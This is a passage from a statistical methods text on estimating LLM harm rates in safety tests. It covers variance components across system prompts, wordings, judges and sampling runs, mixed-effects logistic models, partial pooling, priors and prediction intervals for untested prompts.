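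| Personality | Harm rate, original wording | Mean of ten paraphrases | Range of the paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38% | 46.8% | 40% to 56% |
| Neuroticism | 22% | 36.8% | 24% to 46% |
| Extraversion | 18% | 34.8% | 26% to 48% |
| Conscientiousness | 14% | 20.0% | 12% to 30% |
| Agreeableness | 6% | 18.4% | 8% to 32% |

An analysis of variance on the harm rates of the 50 paraphrases gave F(4, 45) = 31.27 and η² = 0.735, meaning that personality accounts for 73.5% of the total sum of squares. The variance between wordings of the same personality averages 46.1 squared points. The variance of the five personality means is 144.2, but this includes a tenth of the wording variance, or 4.6, because each mean is taken over ten wordings. Subtracting that leaves a variance of 139.6 between personalities. The standard deviation is therefore about 11.8 points between personalities and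 about 6.8 points between wordings.

Much of the difference between wordings could be chance. If each harm rate came from 50 independent yes/no outcomes, chance alone would produce a variance of about 41, leaving 5 for wording. The 5 is a lower limit because every wording was tested on the same requests. A request that succeeds under all ten wordings adds nothing to the differences between them, so chance probably contributes less than 41. The standard deviation due to wording is therefore between 2 and 7 percentage points.

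In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) collected 25 responses to every version of a question, which let them separate the effect of wording from chance variation. They wrote 24 estimation tasks on subjects such as travel and personal finance, varied the details of each to create 12 intents, and tested ten paraphrases. Intent accounted for about half the variance in the three larger models' answers and about a fifth in the two smaller models' answers. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing.

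Park and colleagues' components imply that, in a safety test, ten wordings of one personality are a poor substitute for ten personalities. Ten wordings of one personality estimate the mean over personalities with a standard error of √(139.6 + 4.6), or 12.0 points, compared with 4.3 points for ten personalities with one wording each. Even two personalities with one wording each would have a standard error of 9.6 points, which is lower than the 11.8 points for an unlimited number of wordings of one personality. A developer who tests ten wordings of one personality might not notice the problem, because dividing the standard deviation of the ten harm rates by √10 gives an apparent standard error of about 2 points.

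These figures are rough because the variance between personalities is estimated from only five. If harm rates are normally distributed, a 95% interval for personality's share of the combined variance runs from about 48% to 96%. The five traits are also a complete framework rather than a random sample of personalities. The ranking of personalities also differs between models. The Conscientiousness prompt has the second-lowest harm rate on 13B in its original wording, but the highest of the five on 7B, at 58%.

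The paraphrases also have a higher mean harm rate (31.4%) than the original wordings (19.6%). For all five personalities, the original has a lower rate than the average of its ten paraphrases, and for four of them it has a lower rate than every paraphrase. If the original and its paraphrases were exchangeable, the probability of the original having the lowest rate for at least four personalities would be about 1 in 3,000. GPT-4o's synonyms apparently changed something that affects the model's behavior, although the similarity scores were high. A developer who uses a language model to generate variants of real system prompts could introduce the same kind of shift, and the variance between the paraphrases wouldn't reveal it.

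### Repeated sampling

Larsen (2026) measured the last term in the additive model directly in *The Instability of Safety*, by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures and no system prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

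The figure partly reflects the use of three labels. Averaged over the models, it is 24.9%, but it falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The figure also combines random variation between seeds with any systematic effect of temperature. With the temperature fixed at 1, between 12% and 24% of requests changed label from seed to seed.

Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests received mixed labels across the five runs. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text on all five runs for only 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 18%, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware's parallel calculations. The judge also caused some of the changes, since it assigned mixed labels to nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen's five responses were identical. Park and colleagues used temperature zero, but a second run still might not reproduce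 their harm rates exactly.

These results concern individual requests. The effect on an overall harm rate is smaller because random changes in opposite directions partly cancel, and the variance they add shrinks as the number of responses grows. A single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label from five runs for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A developer can usually accept that much noise when estimating a mean over many system prompts, but not when checking whether a particular request will ever succeed.

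Repeated runs can also make a system look more consistent than it is. When Anand first repeated the judges' scores, 99.8% of the repeats were copies of earlier responses, because the service that relayed the calls had saved them. The estimated noise was zero until Anand noticed the duplicate response identifiers.

### How much of the variation comes from the judge

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied this kind of decomposition to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The data were the responses of four language models to 36 requests. After the removal of three refusals, this left 141 items, each a pair of one request and one response. Three language models judged every item under several wordings of the judging instructions, at several temperatures and with repeated runs.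 Messing's model is

label = μ + item + wording + temperature + judge + five two-way interactions + cell error + repeat noise

The interactions are item-by-wording, item-by-temperature, wording-by-temperature, item-by-judge and wording-by-judge. Cell error includes all higher-order interactions. Items and wordings are random effects, and Messing estimates their variances by REML. Temperature and judge are fixed effects because evaluators choose them deliberately.

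| Source | Share of the variance of the mean |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Wording of the judging instructions | Under 0.5% |
| Repeat noise | Under 0.5% |

Together, the three terms that involve the judge account for 73% of the variance, and for 68% to 83% when any one judge is removed. The judges considered 94% of the responses safe and disagreed mainly about the rest.

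The shares apply to the benchmark's mean, not to single labels. Repeat noise is large for a single label but almost disappears when averaged over thousands of labels. The judge's share is large partly because there were only three judges, so their differences average out far less than those of the 141 items. Three judges are also too few to estimate precisely how much judges vary in general. If their severities were normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the estimate.

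An item-by-judge interaction means that judges disagree about particular cases, not just about how strict to be. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), the judges gave fairly similar ratings to responses about violence, but Claude Haiku rated most responses in another category unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. Subtracting a constant from Haiku's scores wouldn't correct for this disagreement.

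A naive standard error, which counts only the variation between items, was 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected one in Messing's safety data and in a second application on political ideology. The corrected error includes the uncertainty from switching to another judge, so it is too large for an evaluator who will always use the same panel of judges.

Messing then used the components for a decision study of 360 possible designs. The starting point was one judge, one wording and one run for each of the 141 items. Using three judges and three wordings would cost nine times as much and lower the standard error by 49%. If the additional labels were independent, the same increase would lower it by 67%. Using five wordings, three judges and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the starting point and lower the error by a further 5%. With no increase in budget, using fewer items and more judges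 would lower the error by 9%.

### Why the small share for wording does not apply to system prompts

The figure of under 0.5% comes from varying the judge's instructions after the tested models had already written their responses, so it doesn't show how much an operator's system prompt matters. Messing also required every wording to keep the same task, scoring criteria, content and answer format, whereas system prompts for a bank and a companion app have no such restrictions.

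Another of Messing's analyses shows how much this requirement can affect the results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, four wordings of the instructions accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the mean. A fifth wording didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many of their responses were cut off. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. Including it and counting the incomplete responses as wrong would have raised the wordings' share to 70%.

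Messing's results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, are closer to the operator's situation. The variants were harnesses, the software that supplies a model's system prompt and tools and runs it in a loop. Models responded differently to different harnesses, and this interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The benchmark's published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, separated 4 of 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing included variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals separated none.

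The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than it did for AILuminate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12 versions of its instructions, and the measured harm rate varied by up to 24.2 points. Repeating one version many times wouldn't have revealed this variation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about reliability studies, which have to vary the wording to measure the error an evaluator takes on by committing to one version.

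The judge is not always the largest source of variation. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, scores differed less between judges (a spread of 0.080) than between repeated runs of the tested model (0.097). In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a study of safety scoring, the tested model was the largest factor, although judges also had a substantial effect. Some of the study's models had their refusal behavior deliberately removed, which increased the differences between models, but the result also held among the safety-trained models alone. A developer can't assume that each source will account for the same share of variation in a different test, because the shares depend on how varied the models, items and judges are, and on how many of each the test includes.

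### Errors that more requests cannot reduce

Anand treats the tested system as the thing to be measured and asks how reliably a benchmark can distinguish one system from another. The data are 350,000 scores from nine judges on general-purpose benchmarks, not safety tests. Each of the 42 systems is one of 14 language models under one of three prompt configurations. For n(i) items, n(j) judges and n(r) runs, the relative error variance is

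σ²(system × item)/n(i) + σ²(system × judge)/n(j) + σ²(system × item × judge)/(n(i)n(j)) + σ²(noise)/(n(i)n(j)n(r))

The number of items doesn't appear in the system-by-judge term. If a judge favors the style of one model, adding items makes the average score more precise but leaves that preference in it. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability approaches a ceiling:

σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

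On the benchmark MT-Bench, the ceiling is 0.60 with all nine judges as the reference population. Anand had included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. Without those three judges, the ceiling rises to 0.798, just short of the conventional standard of 0.8, and the other three sets of items exceed that standard.

The scoring method matters even more. When judges compared each response with a fixed alternative instead of scoring it from 0 to 5, the ceiling rose to 0.986, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Such comparisons suit a developer who wants to rank system prompts by safety, but they don't produce a harm rate to compare with a limit.

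The same formula applies with system prompts in place of systems. A judge that excuses dangerous details in fiction will underestimate the harm rate under a creative-writing prompt, whether the developer sends 50 requests or 5,000. Park and colleagues used one judge, so their data can't separate this error from real differences between prompts.

Compared with human annotators, GPT-4 missed 13.2% of the harmful responses (5 of 38) and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones (3 of 62). If those error rates were the same under every system prompt, an analyst could correct for them, and 13B's mean harm rate would change only from 24.5% to about 24.0%. But false alarms alone could account for the 4% harm rate under the Performance Engineer prompt. If GPT-4's error rates differ between prompts, some of the apparent variation in safety comes from its judging errors. The researchers would need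 human labels for responses under each of the 15 prompts to check this.

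## Mixed-effects logistic models for refusal and harm rates

The variance components in the last section treat harm rates as unbounded numbers scattered around a mean. This works tolerably for rates like Llama-2-13B's, but badly when most rates are close to zero, as developers hope they will be. In the invented example with two companion apps, the mean harm rate is 3% and the standard deviation between prompts is about 5 points. A normal distribution with those values would give 28% of system prompts a negative harm rate. For Llama-2-13B, with a mean of 24.5% and a between-prompt standard deviation of 15.8 points, the figure would be 6%.

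A mixed-effects logistic model describes the same variation on the log-odds scale. If the harm rate is p, the odds of harm are p/(1 − p), so a harm rate of 20% has odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They have no upper or lower limit, so any sum of effects converts back to a rate between 0 and 100%.

| Harm rate | Log-odds | Harm rate after adding 1 to the log-odds |
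|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | 2.7% |
| 25% | −1.1 | 47.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 73.1% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 96.1% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 99.6% |

Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a rate of 1% by less than 2 percentage points but a rate of 25% by more than 20. The difference between 1% and 3% is therefore much larger on the log-odds scale than one between 41% and 43%. The model also accounts for yes/no outcomes varying less when the rate is near 0 or 100%.

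### The model, a line of code and its output

With the same letters as in the additive model, the log-odds of a harmful response are

log-odds(harm) = β₀ + S + R + SR

The intercept, β₀, is the log-odds for a typical request under a typical system prompt. S is the system prompt's effect, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. R is the request's effect, and SR is the extra effect of combining that system prompt with that request. R and SR are also normally distributed, each with its own standard deviation. The model needs no separate noise term because it treats each response as a weighted coin flip with the resulting probability.

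Suppose β₀ is −4.6, which corresponds to a harm rate of 1%. A companion app with an S of about 2.9 raises the rate to 16%. A request with an R of 2 raises it from 1% to 7% under a typical prompt, and from 16% to nearly 60% under the companion app. The increases differ in percentage points even though the two effects add on the log-odds scale. An interaction on this scale means that the effects don't add.

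In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, one line fits the model without the interaction:

```
glmer(harmful ~ 1 + (1 | prompt) + (1 | request), family = binomial)
```

The label `harmful` is 1 or 0. The first `1` is the intercept, each term in brackets adds a random effect, and `family = binomial` makes the model logistic. An analyst who has several runs of each prompt and request combination can add the interaction as `(1 | prompt:request)`.

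With only Park and colleagues' totals for each system prompt, a reader can fit just the prompt effect:

```
glmer(cbind(harmful, 50 - harmful) ~ 1 + (1 | prompt), family = binomial)
```

For 13B's 15 counts, the output contains three important numbers.

| Output | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.29 | A typical role prompt has a harm rate of 22% |
| Standard error of the intercept | 0.24 | A 95% interval for that typical rate runs from about 14% to 32% |
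| Standard deviation of the prompt effects (τ) | 0.86 | Prompts one standard deviation below and above the typical one have rates of 10% and 39% |

The typical rate of 22% is lower than the mean of 24.5% because the high rates lie further from the middle than the low ones. Averaging the rates over the fitted distribution gives 24.6%, almost exactly the observed mean. A developer who reports the intercept, converted to a percentage, as the average harm rate will understate the average whenever the typical rate is below 50%.

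Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, fitted a logistic mixed model to human ratings of four models' responses to 726 attack requests. The model, the attack strategy and several other features were fixed effects, and requests and annotators were random effects. The standard deviation between requests was 1.92 on the log-odds scale (a variance of 3.67), so a request one standard deviation more effective than average has 6.8 times the odds of succeeding. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, this raises the harm rate from 6.7% to about 33%. The standard deviation between annotators was 0.66, which multiplies the odds by only 1.9.

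The table compares Van Doren and Ford's raw rates with their model's rates for a typical request. The last column averages the model's rates over requests and annotators that vary as much as those in their study.

| Model | Raw rate | Typical request | Average over requests and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 2.8% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 6.7% | 16% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 30.9% | 38% |
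| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 71.5% | 64% |

Van Doren and Ford's figure describes variation between user messages, not system prompts, so it doesn't estimate τ. Variation between requests still affects how to interpret τ, because leaving requests out of a logistic model shrinks the other effects, including τ, toward zero. If Park and colleagues' requests varied as much as Van Doren and Ford's, a model that included them would put 13B's τ at about 1.3 instead of 0.86. Values of τ are therefore comparable only between models with the same terms.

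### Partial pooling

A developer may also want the harm rate under each tested prompt. One option is to use the prompt's own data, which are noisy when there are few responses. Another is to use the overall mean for every prompt, which ignores real differences. A mixed model takes a weighted average of the two, which statisticians call partial pooling. On the probability scale, the weight on the prompt's own rate is the shrinkage factor

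τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

where τ² is the between-prompt variance, σ² is the within-prompt variance and n is the number of responses under that prompt. For 13B, τ² is 0.0250 and σ² is 0.1620. With 50 responses, the factor is 0.0250/(0.0250 + 0.0032), or 0.89. The Philosophy Tutor prompt's observed rate of 64% is 39.5 points above the mean, so the estimate is 24.5 + 0.89 × 39.5, or about 60%. If a rate of 64% came from only five responses (setting aside that 64% of five isn't a whole number), the factor would be 0.44 and the estimate about 42%.

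The logistic model has no formula this simple, but it behaves the same way. It puts Philosophy Tutor at 59% and raises Performance Engineer from 4% to 7%.

The benefit is largest when each prompt has few responses. The next table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for a prompt from 13B's population, treating the mean and variances as known.

| Estimate of one prompt's rate | 5 responses | 50 responses |
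|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own rate | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| The mean of all prompts | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Partial pooling | 11.9 | 5.4 |

These are averages over all prompts, and partial pooling is least accurate for prompts whose rates are far from the average. If a prompt's true rate is 64%, the estimate from five responses will average 42%, so a developer searching for dangerous prompts could overlook it. Collecting more responses under any prompt that looks bad reduces this error, because the shrinkage factor then approaches 1.

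A prompt's estimate also depends on which mean the regression pulls it toward. If the analyst adds product type as a fixed effect, the regression pulls the estimate for a companion app's prompt toward the mean for companion apps instead of the mean for all products. τ then measures only the variation that product type doesn't explain. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study why language models score better in some languages than others. Features such as script, language family and distance from English accounted for 79% of the variance between languages on tests of understanding and 92% on tests of reasoning.

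Park and colleagues found a possible predictor of a system prompt's harm rate. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, using 13B's internal activations just before it began to respond. The training data came from the default condition and the five personality prompts. Across the 15 role prompts, which the classifier had not seen, its average score correlated at 0.61 with the harm rate. As a fixed effect, the score would explain about 37% of the variance in the observed rates. With only 15 prompts, however, an analyst who tries many predictors will find one that fits by chance.

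### How software fits the model

The prompt effects can't be observed directly, so for each candidate pair of β₀ and τ, the software averages the probability of the observed counts over every value the prompt effects might have taken. This average is the likelihood, and the software chooses the pair that maximizes it. The average is an integral with no exact formula in a logistic model, so lme4 approximates it. By default, it uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the function inside the integral with a bell curve matched to its peak. Adaptive quadrature is more accurate because it evaluates the function at several points around the peak, but lme4 offers it only for models with a single random effect.

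Both methods slightly underestimate τ when there are few prompts, for the same reason that ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates other variances. Correcting for having only 15 prompts raises 13B's estimate from 0.86 to about 0.89. Both methods also return a single estimate of τ, which many later calculations treat as exact.

In Bayesian fitting, the analyst specifies prior distributions for β₀ and τ, which express what values are plausible before seeing the data. The software then draws thousands of combinations of β₀, τ and the individual prompt effects in proportion to their probability given the prior and the data. Each draw fully describes the population of prompts, so a forecast for a new prompt can easily include the uncertainty about τ.

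*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for this kind of analysis. By default, the software runs four independent chains of draws, discards the first 2,000 draws from each and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000. The analyst then checks that the chains agree (a statistic called R-hat should be close to 1) and that the sampler reports few or no divergences, which are points where its numerical path broke down. These checks can reveal a failed calculation but not a poor choice of model.

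In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use a mixed-effects model to estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates are 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%). Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the same data are almost identical, because with more than a thousand responses per group, the shrinkage factor is close to 1 and partial pooling changes little. Luettgau and colleagues remark that the usual standard errors are narrower than the model's intervals, but a standard error covers a smaller range than a 95% interval.

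The overall estimate differs much more. A simple average over all the questions gives 78% because most of them test reasoning, while the hierarchical model's estimate is midway between the two domains. Similarly, if a developer collected most of the responses in a safety test under one system prompt, the simple average would mainly reflect that prompt, while the mixed model would give the others more weight.

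### When harms are rare

A test with few harmful responses contains little information about how prompts differ. Park and colleagues' test without attacks produced no harmful responses. With such data, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of β₀, because lowering β₀ always improves the fit, and the data contain no information about τ. A Bayesian fit does give an estimate, but it combines an upper limit from the data with the prior's assumptions.

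A single prompt with no harmful responses causes less trouble. The log-odds estimated from that prompt alone would be minus infinity, but the mixed model also uses data from the other prompts. With 13B's β₀ and τ, a prompt with 0 harmful responses in 50 would have an estimated harm rate of about 5%. This estimate is sensible if the prompt is exchangeable with the others, but too high if, for example, the operator's instructions restrict the model to fixed answers about opening hours.

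A less obvious failure is an estimate of exactly zero for τ, which happens whenever the counts vary no more than they would if every prompt had the same rate. Suppose about half of 15 prompts have a true harm rate of 1% and the rest have 3%, and the developer collects 50 responses under each. The expected counts are 0.5 and 1.5, so the difference is easily lost in chance variation. In roughly 40% of such tests, maximum likelihood would estimate τ as zero despite the threefold difference in true rates.

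When the estimated variance between system prompts is zero, the model reduces to an ordinary logistic regression, with naive standard errors that ignore the clustering. The software usually warns of a "singular fit", but a developer who misses the warning may take the zero as evidence that system prompts don't matter. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* reports a case with simulated yes/no data that were only weakly clustered. A mixed model estimated both variance components as zero, so the final simulation used Miller's clustered formula instead.

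A prior on τ that favors positive values avoids an estimate of zero, but it can strongly influence the result when there are few prompts. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centered on zero. HalfNormal(0.1) puts 95% of its probability on values below 0.2, and HalfNormal(1) puts 95% below 2. Suppose a developer tests ten role prompts, with 50 responses each, and the prompts' observed log-odds imply a τ of 0.86. The table gives approximate results under four priors, and its last column assumes a typical rate of 22%.

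| Prior on τ | Median estimate of τ | 95% interval for τ | Rates one τ below and above the typical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfNormal(0.1) | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 17% and 27% |
| HalfNormal(0.5) | 0.76 | 0.46 to 1.21 | 11% and 37% |
| HalfNormal(1) | 0.88 | 0.50 to 1.54 | 10% and 40% |
| Flat | 0.96 | 0.54 to 1.86 | 10% and 42% |

The three wider priors give similar answers. HalfNormal(0.1) outweighs the data, and its interval excludes the value that fits them best. Luettgau and colleagues use this prior for the spread between domains in their coding and reasoning example. It barely distorts the two accuracy estimates, which rest on thousands of questions, but it would make a forecast for a third domain far too narrow. They recommend checking before the analysis that a prior implies plausible results. For system prompts, an analyst could simulate harm rates from the prior and check whether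 a spread like that of the 15 role prompts would be surprising.

The prior matters more when harms are rarer. At a harm rate of 1%, even 200 responses per prompt produce only about two harmful ones, so each prompt's log-odds are much less certain than in this example. A careful analyst would fit the model under at least two priors and report all the results if they differ.

### Comparing two models across the same system prompts

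A developer deciding whether to replace one language model with another needs to estimate the difference between them. The simplest mixed model adds a fixed effect for the language model, which assumes that switching models changes the log-odds by the same amount under every system prompt. A random slope lets the difference vary from prompt to prompt:

```
glmer(harmful ~ model + (1 + model | prompt) + (1 | request), family = binomial)
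```

The term `(1 + model | prompt)` gives each system prompt its own baseline and its own difference between the models. The output then includes the average difference, the standard deviation of the differences, and the correlation between baselines and differences.

Comparing the two Llama models requires the random slope because the difference between them varies by prompt. 7B's log-odds of harm are 3.5 higher than 13B's under the Frontend Developer prompt but 1.7 lower under Philosophy Tutor. Across the 15 prompts, the average difference is 1.37, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 4. After removing sampling error, the standard deviation of the differences is about 1.4, as large as the average. If the differences follow a normal distribution, 7B would be the safer model under about 16% of role prompts, compared with 2 of the 15 tested.

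The standard error of the average difference is about 0.38 with the random slope and about 0.12 without it. Omitting the slope repeats the mistake psychologists made when they treated sampled words as fixed. With the slope included, the 95% interval for the average difference runs from about 0.5 to 2.2, which still excludes zero.

Adding a random effect for test items makes comparisons between language models more precise when the models answer the same items, because it accounts for differences in item difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* demonstrates this with six language models that answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. Its first mixed model had a random effect for subject but none for question. The standard error of a difference between two language models was 1.57 percentage points, close to the error from treating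 each as having answered separate questions. Adding an effect for question within subject reduced it to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

In a test of system prompts, the equivalent term is `(1 | prompt:request)`, which gives each combination of prompt and request an effect shared by all the language models. A developer who includes only `(1 | prompt)` loses most of the benefit of sending both models the same requests. But the six-model analysis has no random slope for subject, so its error of 1.30 points doesn't account for the possibility that the models would rank differently in other subjects. A developer who wants to generalize to new system prompts needs both `(1 | prompt:request)` and a random slope for prompt.

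How much the differences between models change from one benchmark to another depends on what the benchmarks measure. In Uppadhyay and colleagues' analysis of seven models, overall differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance in tests of understanding. In tests of reasoning, the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for the largest share, 46.3%, so a model's lead on one reasoning benchmark did not reliably predict its position on another. Neither result concerns safety, but the Llama models' harm rates resemble the reasoning results.

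### Finding clusters when nobody has labeled them

A mixed model requires specifying which responses belong to the same group. The natural grouping is by system prompt, but some prompts may also be similar to each other. For example, the 15 role prompts include both a Data Analyst and a Lead Data Analyst. If those two prompts are nearly the same, they add less information than two unrelated prompts would.

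Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, propose a way to find such families automatically. They studied test items rather than system prompts, and their method has four steps:

1. Convert each item to an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. Treat the number of clusters as unknown and, for each possible number, group the items by the similarity of their embeddings.
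3. Give all the items in a cluster the same success rate, and weight each possible number of clusters by how well it explains the results.
4. Average the success rates over the clusters, counting each cluster equally regardless of its size.

One study applied the method to two small language models and four sets of attacks from Garak, a security testing tool. The method reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73% compared with statistical models that ignored clusters of similar attacks. Treating every attack as independent overstated the number of independent items by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set of attacks, the simple averages for the two language models were 31% and 21%, but the corrected figures were 26% and 24%. Most of the apparent difference came from a few large families of similar attacks.

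For the first model on that set, the corrected interval was 24% to 28%, much narrower than the naive interval of 22% to 40%. It also excluded the 20% that the same method gave when people had labeled the clusters. One reason the interval is so narrow is that the method gives each cluster a separate rate with a fixed, flat prior and doesn't estimate how much clusters vary. The interval therefore describes the average over the tested clusters, like the mean over the tested prompts, and leaves out uncertainty about untested clusters.

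For system prompts, similar wording is also an uncertain guide to similar safety. The two data analyst roles have similar harm rates on 13B (12% and 18%), but the rates for English Tutor and Philosophy Tutor are 18% and 64%. A more flexible approach would let the correlation between two prompts decline as their embeddings become less similar. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) mentions this possibility but models each test item separately, because the alternative needs further assumptions and much more computation. Fifteen prompts would provide little data to check those assumptions.

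### When clustered standard errors are enough

If the developer wants only the average harm rate, and each system prompt has the same number of responses, the mixed model adds little. For 13B, the clustered interval for the mean is 15% to 34%, and the logistic model's interval for a typical prompt is 14% to 32%. The clustered method takes one line of arithmetic, requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution and never fails to converge. Its main weakness is that it can greatly underestimate the spread when there are few prompts or harmful responses, but the mixed model has the same weakness.

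Modeling can help developers answer questions that a clustered standard error can't. A clustered standard error doesn't provide an estimate for an individual prompt or a distribution for forecasting the next one, and it doesn't separate the effects of prompts from those of requests. *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a set of slides by a statistician, calls Miller's approach "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" and recommends regression models, with logistic regression for pass/fail results.

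The mixed model can also be more precise than simple averages. When Keller and colleagues analyzed 22 language models on three benchmarks, the two methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model's confidence intervals were narrower. NIST attributes the gain to additional assumptions and claims it only when the mixed model is well specified. The analysis also revealed differences that averages conceal. A group of language models had the same average accuracy, about 83%, on two sets of reasoning questions. In the set that used simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. They were less consistent on each question in the set that tested logical fallacies, but their accuracy varied less between questions.

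The 2026 ICML paper *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods: naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples items, a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, and a hierarchical Bayesian model. It estimates how much additional reasoning effort improves performance on a benchmark of multi-step tasks, using different amounts of data. The Bayesian estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful when each task is expensive to run, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a strong prior, such as HalfNormal(0.1) for τ, also makes estimates stable and can keep them at the wrong value.

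The assumption that system prompts' effects follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale is the one most likely to fail. The invented data have no system prompts with harm rates between 1% and 16%, but a single normal distribution fitted to them would predict many with rates of 3% or 5%. Adding product type as a fixed effect would solve the problem, but only if the developer knows to include it. Comparing the two methods can help detect some errors of this kind. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* recommends treating disagreement between the clustered and model-based standard errors as a possible sign of uneven correlation within clusters. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model is right, since both methods can give a reasonable standard error for the mean even when the model describes individual prompts badly.

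## Predicting the harm rate under an untested system prompt

A developer who has tested a model under 15 customers' system prompts needs a prediction interval to tell a sixteenth customer what harm rate to expect. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the harm rate under one new system prompt. A confidence interval for the mean isn't enough, because it describes the average over all customers.

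### From the spread between prompts to a prediction interval

The new prompt's true harm rate is μ + u, the population mean plus the prompt's own deviation. The developer's best forecast is the estimated mean. That forecast can be wrong because the new prompt deviates from the population mean, and because the estimate of the mean is itself off. The new prompt played no part in the test, so these two errors are independent and their variances add:

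prediction interval = estimated mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the between-prompt variance and SE is the clustered standard error of the mean. For C prompts with n responses each, SE² is (τ² + σ²/n)/C, which approaches zero as the developer tests more prompts. The separate τ² in the formula doesn't shrink, because the new customer will still have only one prompt.

The formula comes from medical meta-analysis, where it uses the combined results of several studies to predict what a doctor can expect in a new setting. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed taking t from a t distribution with C − 2 degrees of freedom to allow for the uncertainty in τ². *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this choice ad hoc, and Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals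 in meta-analysis*, use C − 1. The choice hardly matters with 15 prompts, where t is 2.16 or 2.14, but it matters more with five, where t is 3.18 or 2.78.

For Llama-2-13B's role prompts, the mean harm rate is 24.5%, τ is 15.8 percentage points and the standard error of the mean is 4.3 points. The square root of the sum of the squares of τ and the standard error is 16.4 points, and the 95% prediction interval runs from −11% to 60%. A harm rate can't be negative, and calculating the interval on the log-odds scale avoids this problem.

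On the log-odds scale, the mixed model's intercept is −1.29, with a standard error of 0.24, and τ is 0.86. The prediction interval is −1.29 ± 2.16 × 0.89, or −3.22 to 0.64, which corresponds to harm rates of about 4% to 65%. Correcting τ for the small number of prompts raises the upper limit to 67%. The confidence interval for the mean is only 15% to 34%. For Llama-2-7B, the same calculation gives a prediction interval of roughly 10% to 91%. This interval is very wide but still excludes 7B's default rate of 2%, so the default condition doesn't look like another draw from the population of role prompts.

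Researchers already calculate intervals for proportions this way. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of research on breathlessness, used log-odds because most of its proportions were below 20% or above 80%. Its interval extended two τ on either side of the mean and left out the standard error. For 13B, that shortcut would give an interval of 5% to 61%.

The next table shows what would happen if the developer tested more or fewer prompts but the estimates for 13B stayed the same. The median is the harm rate under a typical prompt.

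| Prompts tested | 95% confidence interval for the median rate | 95% prediction interval for one new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% to 47% | 1% to 85% |
| 15 | 14% to 32% | 4% to 65% |
| 50 | 17% to 26% | 5% to 61% |
| 500 | 20% to 23% | 5% to 60% |
| Unlimited | 22% | 5% to 60% |

Going from 5 prompts to 15 narrows the prediction interval considerably, mostly because the developer learns more about τ. Adding more prompts after that barely narrows it, because at 15 prompts the spread between prompts already accounts for 93% of the variance under the square root.

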